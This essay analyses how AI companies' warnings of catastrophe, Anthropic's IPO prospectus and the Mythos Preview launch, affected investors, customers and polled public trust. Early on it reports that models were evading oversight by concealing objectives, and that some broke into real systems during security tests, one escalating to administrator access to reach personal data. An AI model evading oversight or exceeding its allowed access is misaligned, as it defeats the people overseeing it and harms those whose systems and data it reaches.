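ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) quotes in full the prospectus sentence that made headlines. In it, Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not take appropriate precautions. Anthropic was more direct about nearer dangers, writing that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could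 help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards were "incomplete".

Anthropic also told investors that its models were becoming harder to monitor because they were getting better at evading oversight, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and might come to work faster than human reviewers could follow. The company's ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. Mills writes that four models had already broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests, and that one used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access and reach someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Its lawyers had good reason to include these incidents, because a company can mislead investors by describing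 something that has already happened as only a possibility.

For shareholders, the most concrete passage about catastrophe is probably the one on insurance. Anthropic warned that an AI accident could do more damage than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company would have to pay the rest itself. But shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt Anthropic, further damage would not add to their losses.

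This limit makes extinction an awkward subject for a prospectus. Semafor, which tried drafting the passage itself in September, called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". The State of AI, an online publication, predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as legal liability, reputational damage and trouble with regulators. They mostly did, although the prospectus still uses the word "existential". Chakravorti objects that such a document covers the risks to investors but has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

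The prospectus also lists public resistance to AI as a risk. Anthropic told investors that data centers had caused controversy over land, water and electricity, and that new rules or charges could hurt its business. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company also wrote that its positions, values, lobbying and "statements by our executives" had attracted criticism from influential political figures. It said this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, and that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

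In that passage, Anthropic gave investors a version of the backfire view. It reported the criticism as fact and would be legally answerable if that were untrue. The harms it said could follow are weaker evidence, because lawyers include risks of almost any size and Anthropic did not say how likely these were. The passage also covers more than catastrophic-risk warnings, since Anthropic's public positions included the limits on military use that led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

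### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wants to claim a great mission but "also sound as much as possible like a normal company". The wording supports him, because "concerns have been raised" means only that some people are worried and leaves open whether Anthropic's leaders agree. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but readers couldn't infer that from the sentence in the prospectus.

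Other parts of the prospectus make AI sound extraordinary. Anthropic predicted that AI would transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. Its founders wrote to prospective shareholders that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay describes the combination of enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. If Anthropic used danger to sell its shares, it did so more in the founders' letter, where it could choose its words fairly freely, than in the risk factors.

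A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a passage that could serve as both a warning and an advertisement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company said it might "imminently" see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The phrase comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-written safety rules, and reaching that point would trigger extra precautions. An investor could also take it as news that Claude was about to make Anthropic's research much faster. Mowshowitz considers this kind of self-improvement the core of the company's business plan, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue it. In September, Amodei had given the same development as a reason to slow down.

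### Softer language before the sale

There is little public evidence that investors asked AI companies to soften their language about extinction, though investors and companies both have an obvious reason to want softer language before a share sale. No named investor appears to have described making such a request, and the companies' statements in the months before the sale only partly fit the claim.

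In August, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was reportedly already answering questions from potential investors in San Francisco. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the prospectus would present public hostility to AI as a key risk. On September 1, OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares, said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that the company would at first limit the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

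Amodei then published his first call for a slowdown, six weeks before the prospectus appeared. If investors had asked him to keep quiet, he ignored them when it mattered most. The sale still went ahead. Two days after the essay, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) cited several people who said Anthropic was still likely to go public that year.

Anthropic's tone was gentler in its roadshow, the presentation a company makes to investors before an initial public offering (IPO). In the roadshow video, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully. These remarks are milder than his essays about AI's dangers, but he had also been writing about its benefits since 2024.

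Lawyers could have urged restraint even if no investor had asked for it. American law limits what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares, to keep it from stirring up demand outside the prospectus. Amodei's second call for a slowdown came on November 30, after the sale had closed. That timing is as consistent with legal caution as with pressure from investors.

Sounding like a normal company may also hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by late November Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Employees who joined because they took its warnings seriously may be harder to keep if they think it has toned those warnings down for shareholders.

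### The sale

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that it sold 980 million at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. SpaceX had gone public at a higher value, $1.77 trillion. Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Based on the figures in the company's announcement, about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the total raised to about $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

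When trading opened on November 19, the shares jumped as much as 34%. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day on worries about the outlook for AI.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, close to the average of nearly a fifth for new American listings since 1980. Such gains are common partly because banks set the price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares. Anthropic did well to match the average on a bad day for the market, but shares in companies that have never mentioned extinction often rise as much.

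The warning also probably doesn't explain the extra $5 above the planned range. Rijo notes that the range was still blank in the prospectus Anthropic filed on November 2. The banks therefore set the range of $70 to $78 after investors had had at least a week to read the risk factors, so the banks could already allow for any effect on demand. They clearly underestimated demand, but had no special reason to misjudge the effect of one sentence about extinction.

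### What buyers thought they were paying for

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, links the high price to strong demand for the Claude models and for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The sales figures make this plausible. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. More than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the past year. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

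An investor who had also backed OpenAI and SpaceX told the Financial Times that Anthropic led in "performance, positioning, and what people want exposure to", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. The last of these is demand from other investors. Until November, anyone who wanted to buy shares in a leading AI developer on the stock market had to choose a company such as Google or SpaceX, which also has many other businesses. Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, so some buyers were probably paying more because the shares were scarce.

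Analysts who looked for weaknesses in Anthropic mostly found ordinary business ones. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes said the company needed to secure computing power and energy, stay accurate enough for people to trust its product, and become hard for clients to replace in their work. He did not see regulation as a hurdle. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, considered dependence on a few suppliers to be the risk that the price already reflected.

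The closest analysts came to discussing catastrophe was a worry about Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to pay less. Those investors would be worried about Anthropic's caution rather than about AI itself. The founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so shareholders who think the company gives up too much profit for safety cannot outvote them.

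None of these remarks treats the threat of extinction as a reason to buy or avoid the shares. But people do not always tell reporters, or even know, why they bought something. An investor impressed by a warning might say only that they were confident in Anthropic's technology.

### What the price can show

If most large investors refused to own a company that warns of human extinction, Anthropic could not have sold $93.5 billion of shares at a price above its own range. The warning may still have lowered the price somewhat, because a company with the same sales and no such warning might have sold its shares at $90.

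If the warnings raised the price, investors should have valued Anthropic more highly than its business would explain. Its last private funding round, in May, valued it at $965 billion. Between then and the share sale, Amodei published his September call for a slowdown and Anthropic included extinction risk in its prospectus. The table compares each valuation with Anthropic's revenue at the time, using second-quarter revenue for May and third-quarter revenue for November.

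| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue in the quarter | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue at that rate for a year | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Value as a multiple of yearly revenue | 21 | 22 |

The multiple hardly changed, so revenue growth can account for almost all of the increase in value. A defender of the sales-pitch view could argue that the warnings kept the multiple from falling, since revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third and AI shares had dropped sharply in early November. Something may have held the multiple up, but the warnings are only one candidate. Publicly traded shares are usually worth more than a private company's shares, which are hard to sell, and Anthropic's newest models may have made its prospects look better than its third-quarter results did.

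Prediction-market prices from before the listing could provide a closer test. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that news of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lowered the company's expected value by about 4%. The same markets could show how that value changed in the hours after the risk factors appeared, provided no other news arrived at the same time. Any change would probably be small, because Amodei had been warning of catastrophe for years and few large investors are likely to have first learned of the risk from the prospectus.

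The share price is an even worse guide to what investors think about extinction itself. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by leaving their money in the bank, and might as well own the shares in case the prediction is wrong.

The early swings in the share price would also hide a modest effect in either direction. The price fell from a peak of about $111 on November 19 to below $83 the following week, while the risk factors stayed the same.

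## Whether danger warnings win or lose customers

Customers can often judge an AI company's warnings better than investors can, because they use the product. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and kept off general sale because of its hacking ability. Banks were testing it within days, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. But the model was good at hacking, so businesses may have wanted it for that ability, regardless of Anthropic's warnings.

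### The announcement

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers did not know about, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

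Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without releasing the model commercially.

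The partners' interest is weaker evidence than it seems that danger warnings attract customers. Many had already used the model for several weeks before the public announcement, so the announcement cannot have persuaded them to try it, though Anthropic may have warned them privately. They also paid little or nothing at first, because Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, it planned to charge $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

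### How the banks responded

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders in Washington to make sure that banks were defending their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). By the following Monday, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, told analysts the bank was "supplementing" its defences. Canada's banking regulator also named Mythos in an April email to banks' technology chiefs, according to Stanciuc's *Canada’s banking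 regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026).

No large bank appears to have publicly turned away from Anthropic because of the warning. But Trump administration officials encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses, and a bank cannot easily ignore a product that the Treasury recommends. Banks are also favourite targets for hackers, so their reaction is weak evidence of how companies in other industries, such as furniture makers, would respond.

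Seven months later, Anthropic said that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 were its customers. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays was using Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day and that Citadel was using it for financial modelling. The April warning may have helped Anthropic's sales staff get meetings, but a bank that only wanted protection from hackers had no reason to use Claude for ordinary office tasks like these.

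### The missing numbers

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Mashable that Anthropic had left out facts experts needed to check its claims. The company did not say how often the model reported flaws that did not exist, how the model compared with existing security tools, or how much work human reviewers had done. Khlaaf suspected Anthropic was looking for investment, and said that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while keeping outsiders from checking its claims.

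The rate of false alarms matters to a buyer because somebody has to check each report. If each check took an hour, an engineer would need 1,250 hours to confirm 1,000 real flaws when a fifth of the reports were false alarms, and 10,000 hours when nine-tenths were. Anthropic's examples show that the model could find important flaws, but a company could not use those examples to estimate what the search would cost.

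flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post, points out that the 244-page system card gives no count of unknown flaws at all. The word "thousands" appears in it once, about transcripts that Anthropic reviewed in a different test. The claim of thousands of flaws came from the launch posts. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep details secret until developers had fixed the flaws, but it could have published a rate of false alarms without helping any attacker.

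Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones. He wrote that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in simplified tests. He felt that "we were played", but he also thought the demonstration proved that better regulation was necessary.

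### Later tests of the model

Independent tests soon confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it on puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier models, whose hacking abilities were already improving fast.

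According to the institute's figures, as summarised by the blog AppSec Adventures, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Marcus's "incrementally better" fits the average step counts, but an attacker who takes over the whole network in three of ten attempts is much more dangerous than one who always stops halfway.

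The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no security software, as The Decoder explains, so the April results could not show whether Mythos would get into a well-defended bank. The tests also did not resolve Khlaaf's questions about false alarms and human review.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that pace. Anthropic had been right that its rivals would soon have similar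 abilities.

### Separating the warning from the ability

OpenAI's GPT-2, a much weaker model, is the main precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers called it too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning drew a lot of attention but could not win customers, because OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020.

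Mythos was very capable, and Anthropic also warned that it was dangerous. To isolate the effect of the warning, we would need to see how businesses respond to an equally capable hacking model whose maker announces it without mentioning danger. OpenAI could have provided that comparison, but it restricted access to the security tool it released soon after Sam Altman mocked Anthropic's "fear-based marketing", as Fast Company's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* points out. OpenAI may have copied a successful tactic, or it may have found that its own tool was dangerous too.

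A boast alone about finding flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox would probably have interested the banks too, but the warning that attackers would soon have the same ability gave them a reason to act quickly. Jensen Huang suggested something similar when he spoke of creating demand by creating a problem.

Withholding Mythos may also have cost Anthropic revenue, though people disagree about how much. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thought that releasing the model would probably push Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Wiblin gave no source for this figure and did not consider that the model might not have been ready. If it wasn't, the post argues, withholding it cost Anthropic nothing and built excitement before the share sale.

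Anthropic's later results suggest that Wiblin's figure was much too high. On June 9 the company launched two Mythos-class models with new safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). They were on sale for the whole third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. The two-month delay could still have been expensive. If these models would have raised revenue by 20% during the delay, Anthropic gave up about $1.5 billion, or less if it lacked the computing power to serve many more customers.

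Anthropic eventually made its restrictions part of its product. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, with stronger hacking abilities and fewer automatic refusals. The companies in the original programme moved to a level called Specialized Access.

### What business buyers ask about

Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety research and selling to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". This is plausible, since research on making a model follow instructions should also make it less likely to embarrass a corporate customer, though Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it. But he was describing the benefits of making Claude reliable, and a company could do that research without mentioning extinction.

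Axios credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. This explanation does not depend on the company's reputation for caution, although that reputation may have made it easier to win those customers.

Published surveys provide little evidence on whether a supplier's safety reputation affects purchasing. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people at organisations with at least 100 employees and consultants who advise such organisations. In September 2026, 23% named the price per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August. The survey covers computing platforms, so it is only a rough guide to how companies choose a model. Among organisations planning to adopt a new platform, 91% had no finance-reviewed figure for the return on their existing AI. Many businesses therefore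 buy without knowing how well their last purchase worked, so reputation, fashion and perhaps warnings could influence them.

*Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Riverbed survey that found firms kept spending heavily on AI even though they didn't trust parts of it. Riverbed sells software that monitors companies' computer systems, so it benefits when managers worry about whether their technology works. If the finding is right, though, a warning could make buyers more suspicious of AI without reducing sales.

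Buyers have objected more clearly to a safeguard than to a warning. Anthropic wanted to monitor use of its strongest models for hacking and other abuse, which meant keeping some user data. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps no copy of what they send. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that such terms can matter more to buyers than a model's test scores.

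Anthropic partly gave way. On September 1 it announced a system, developed with more than 100 customers, that looks for misuse but keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero data retention, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Anthropic probably made this exception because the rule threatened sales.

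The safeguards also weakened the answers to some requests. A dispute with the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June, and the company brought it back with extra controls. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers requests that trigger these controls. A programmer doing legitimate security work could therefore pay for Fable 5 and sometimes get an answer from the weaker model.

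Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter to data retention, customers' dislike of several Opus models, how impressive OpenAI's Astra was, and possibly slower business in summer. He does not list fear of catastrophe. This is one close observer's opinion, not a survey of customers, but it suggests that acting on a danger can lose more business than talking about it.

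### Rising use

AI use kept growing as the warnings became more frequent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Gallup's figure for occasional use was 21% in 2023, around the time of the statement on extinction. A quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

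Anthropic, which warns more than most, grew much faster than that. Its third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% from a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of that revenue came from customers who pay per token and can usually cut their spending quickly. If the September call for a slowdown had driven many of them away immediately, the loss should have started to show in that quarter's revenue.

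The revenue figures rule out a mass loss of customers, but they do not show that the warnings were harmless. If 58% of employees would have used AI at work had no company warned of catastrophe, the warnings would have kept one employee in twenty from using it, and Gallup would still have reported a steep rise. Employers also heavily influence whether employees use AI at work, so a frightened employee may use it because a manager has bought it.

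The same problem affects the claim that warnings bring in customers. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that began a week before the Mythos announcement. But Anthropic did not put models of that class on general sale until June 9, and withdrew them three days later, so nearly all the growth came from other models. The publicity may have made those other models look better too, but Claude was already selling fast, and businesses may have found more uses for it.

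Differences between industries provide a little evidence about whether warnings drive customers away. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the Census figures. Their staff probably hear more about its dangers than most people do, so hearing a warning can't by itself keep many of these firms away. But these firms also have unusually strong reasons to buy software that writes code and text, and a warning might matter more to a business that expects to gain less.

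### People who stay away

No published survey appears to have counted the people who avoid AI mainly because they fear a catastrophe. Other reasons to be wary of AI are easier to identify. The companies that insisted on zero data retention were worried about privacy, and people who have caught a chatbot inventing facts have reason to distrust its accuracy.

People have less reason to avoid AI over extinction risk than over privacy, because someone who stops using a chatbot stops sending it private information but remains exposed to any catastrophe AI might cause. Quitting over extinction risk makes sense mainly as a boycott, for people who don't want to fund a company they think is endangering everyone. A boycotter might switch to another company's subscription, which would hurt the first company without reducing AI use.

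Fear of catastrophe may also add to a more general dislike of AI, so a person who says "I just don't trust it" may have been influenced by warnings without mentioning them. Researchers could ask non-users to explain in their own words why they don't use AI before showing them a list of reasons, and then ask which reason would have to change before they tried it. They would need a large sample. If 3% of the employees who don't use AI at work avoid it because they fear catastrophe, a survey of 1,000 employees would find only about 14 such people, too few to tell whether their number was rising.

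## What polls show about public trust

Americans are wary of AI and trust the people who sell it even less. But most of that distrust predates September 2026, when AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe dominated the news. Polls taken around that time showed mostly small changes, and one showed that AI had become more popular.

### How Americans rate AI

The table gives seven US polls from 2026. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports the NBC News figures, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's, and *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports those from Reuters/Ipsos. The pollsters published the other four themselves: the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026); Quinnipiac University, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); Gallup, in *Americans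 Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey with Bentley University; and Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

| Poll | Interviews | Question | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 1,330 adult citizens, February 17–March 20 | AI's effect on the United States over the next decade | 17% | 42% |
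| NBC News | 1,000 registered voters, February 27–March 3 | View of AI | 26% | 46% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, March 19–23 | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life | 34% | 55% |
| Pew | Adults, June 22–28 | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, or equally both | 9% | 52% |
| Bentley-Gallup | Adults, 2026 | More good or more harm, or equal amounts | 9% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, September 17–20 | AI's effect on society | 11% | 39% |
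| Navigator | Adults, October 1–5 | Favourable or unfavourable view of AI | 46% | 45% |

The results differ partly because the polls offered different answer choices. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac made them choose between harm and good, which probably explains much of the 16-point difference between the two polls' figures for harm.

In the NBC poll, AI's net rating (the positive share minus the negative share) was −20. Of the people, organisations and countries in the poll, only the Democratic Party and Iran rated lower. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out President Trump's deportations, rated slightly higher, at −18.

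Pew has asked its question since 2021, when 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. News reports often compare the latest figure with the one from 2021, which makes a single jump look like a steady climb. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the statement on extinction in May 2023, so yearly figures cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warning. But if each new warning had increased public concern, the figure should have kept rising after 2023, unless something else was reassuring people.

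In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. AI leaders were warning of catastrophe throughout the two years in which it fell. The 2026 increase was sharpest among adults under 30, 47% of whom now see more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. In this age group, 20% have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30%. Among all adults, that share fell from 31% to 27% but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

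Opinion is more favourable in much of the world. Stanford data cited by Axios show that the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Respondents to Pew's survey of 37 countries were gloomier about the economy. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is growing in some places and is most widespread in high-income countries. The warnings alone do not explain these differences, since people everywhere can read what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman say, although Americans probably hear more of the warnings than most.

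### The technology, the companies and their leaders

AI companies are less popular than AI itself. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that in July, 23% of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably. In its national survey two months later, 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. The two surveys covered different people, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

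Quinnipiac found in late September that 74% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to govern themselves, a figure that Anthropic, as an AI company, had little reason to understate.

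If warnings damaged a company's reputation, we might expect the public to think worse of the leaders who warn most. Navigator's October survey asked about four company leaders. Among people with an opinion, 39% viewed Elon Musk favourably, 37% Altman, 34% Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 33% Amodei. Amodei, who has warned more than the others, did about as well as Zuckerberg, who did not sign the 2023 statement. But 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman. In a sample of 1,000, about 180 people would have rated Amodei, giving a margin of error of about seven points. Opinions of Musk and Zuckerberg also depend on politics and social media at least as much as on AI.

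In an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, against roughly 70% for Altman and Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Young adults may know Amodei better than their elders do, but so few Americans recognise him that three-quarters of young adults are unlikely to have formed a view of him. Many probably distrusted him as an AI executive they had never heard of, so the survey may not show that he is distrusted more than his rivals.

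Ratings of the companies by name would be hard to interpret too, because people know Google for its search engine and Meta for Facebook. Navigator describes views of the leading AI companies as mixed. No poll appears to have asked people both to rate each company and to say which ones had warned of catastrophe. There is no clear sign that the public thinks better or worse of the companies that have given such warnings.

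### What people fear most

Many Americans say they fear an AI catastrophe when pollsters ask about one. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. In a poll covered by Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most people also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but they want to slow development rather than stop it.

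People give extinction less weight when they can compare it with other dangers. In Anthropic's survey, reported in June, people said how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. The most common worry was job losses (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think without AI (56%), misinformation (52%), and then crime and mass surveillance. Far fewer people worried about AI running out of control than about people misusing it.

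The order of concerns is similar in other polls, although the lists differ. In Navigator's October survey, 75% were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using AI, for example in cyberattacks, and 72% about fake content flooding the internet. AI acting autonomously was also among the greatest worries, which may reflect the news in September. In a July poll of contested districts, the most worrying messages were about harm to children and rising prices. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

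Electricity prices appear mainly in questions about data centers. In March, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would oppose one in their community, and 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs as a reason. About 47% of all adults therefore opposed a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs. The only other reasons respondents could choose were water use and noise, so the poll could not show how many objected because they feared AI itself.

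None of these polls ranks extinction against jobs, electricity prices, children's safety and misinformation in a single list. Such a list would help because someone can be sincerely concerned about extinction and still vote based on electricity prices.

### Before and after September 2026

Lange reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of the September warnings, in which major AI companies called for a slowdown. If such warnings quickly turn people against AI, polls taken afterwards should show it. The table compares answers to the same questions on two dates.

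| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, September 17–20 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September 24–27 |
| I would oppose a data center in my community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March | 72%, September 24–27 |
| I have an unfavourable view of AI (Navigator) | 51%, September | 45%, October 1–5 |

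The first row fits the backfire view best. If the 69% who followed the news had become four points more negative and nobody else had changed, the total would have risen about three points, as it did. But if Reuters/Ipsos polled about as many people in August as in September, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems could also have caused the rise.

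Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life fell slightly between March and September, by less than the margin of error. Fear of catastrophe could still have grown over that period, because a person can expect AI to be useful in daily life now and to endanger humanity in ten years. Quinnipiac's March release reports no question about existential risk, so there is no March figure to compare with September's 73%.

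The change in Navigator's polls is harder to reconcile with the backfire view. If the September interviews took place before Amodei's essay, AI became more popular during the weeks when its makers were warning about it. If they took place after the essay, any damage had largely disappeared by early October. AI's net rating rose by 16 points among Republicans, to +15, and by 22 points among men aged 55 and over, to +12, returning both groups to about their December 2025 levels.

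Trump may have contributed to the recovery among Republicans. On September 29, two days before Navigator began its October interviews, he met AI executives at the White House and announced that the industry would police itself. But 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about the meeting or Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", so neither can have changed many minds directly.

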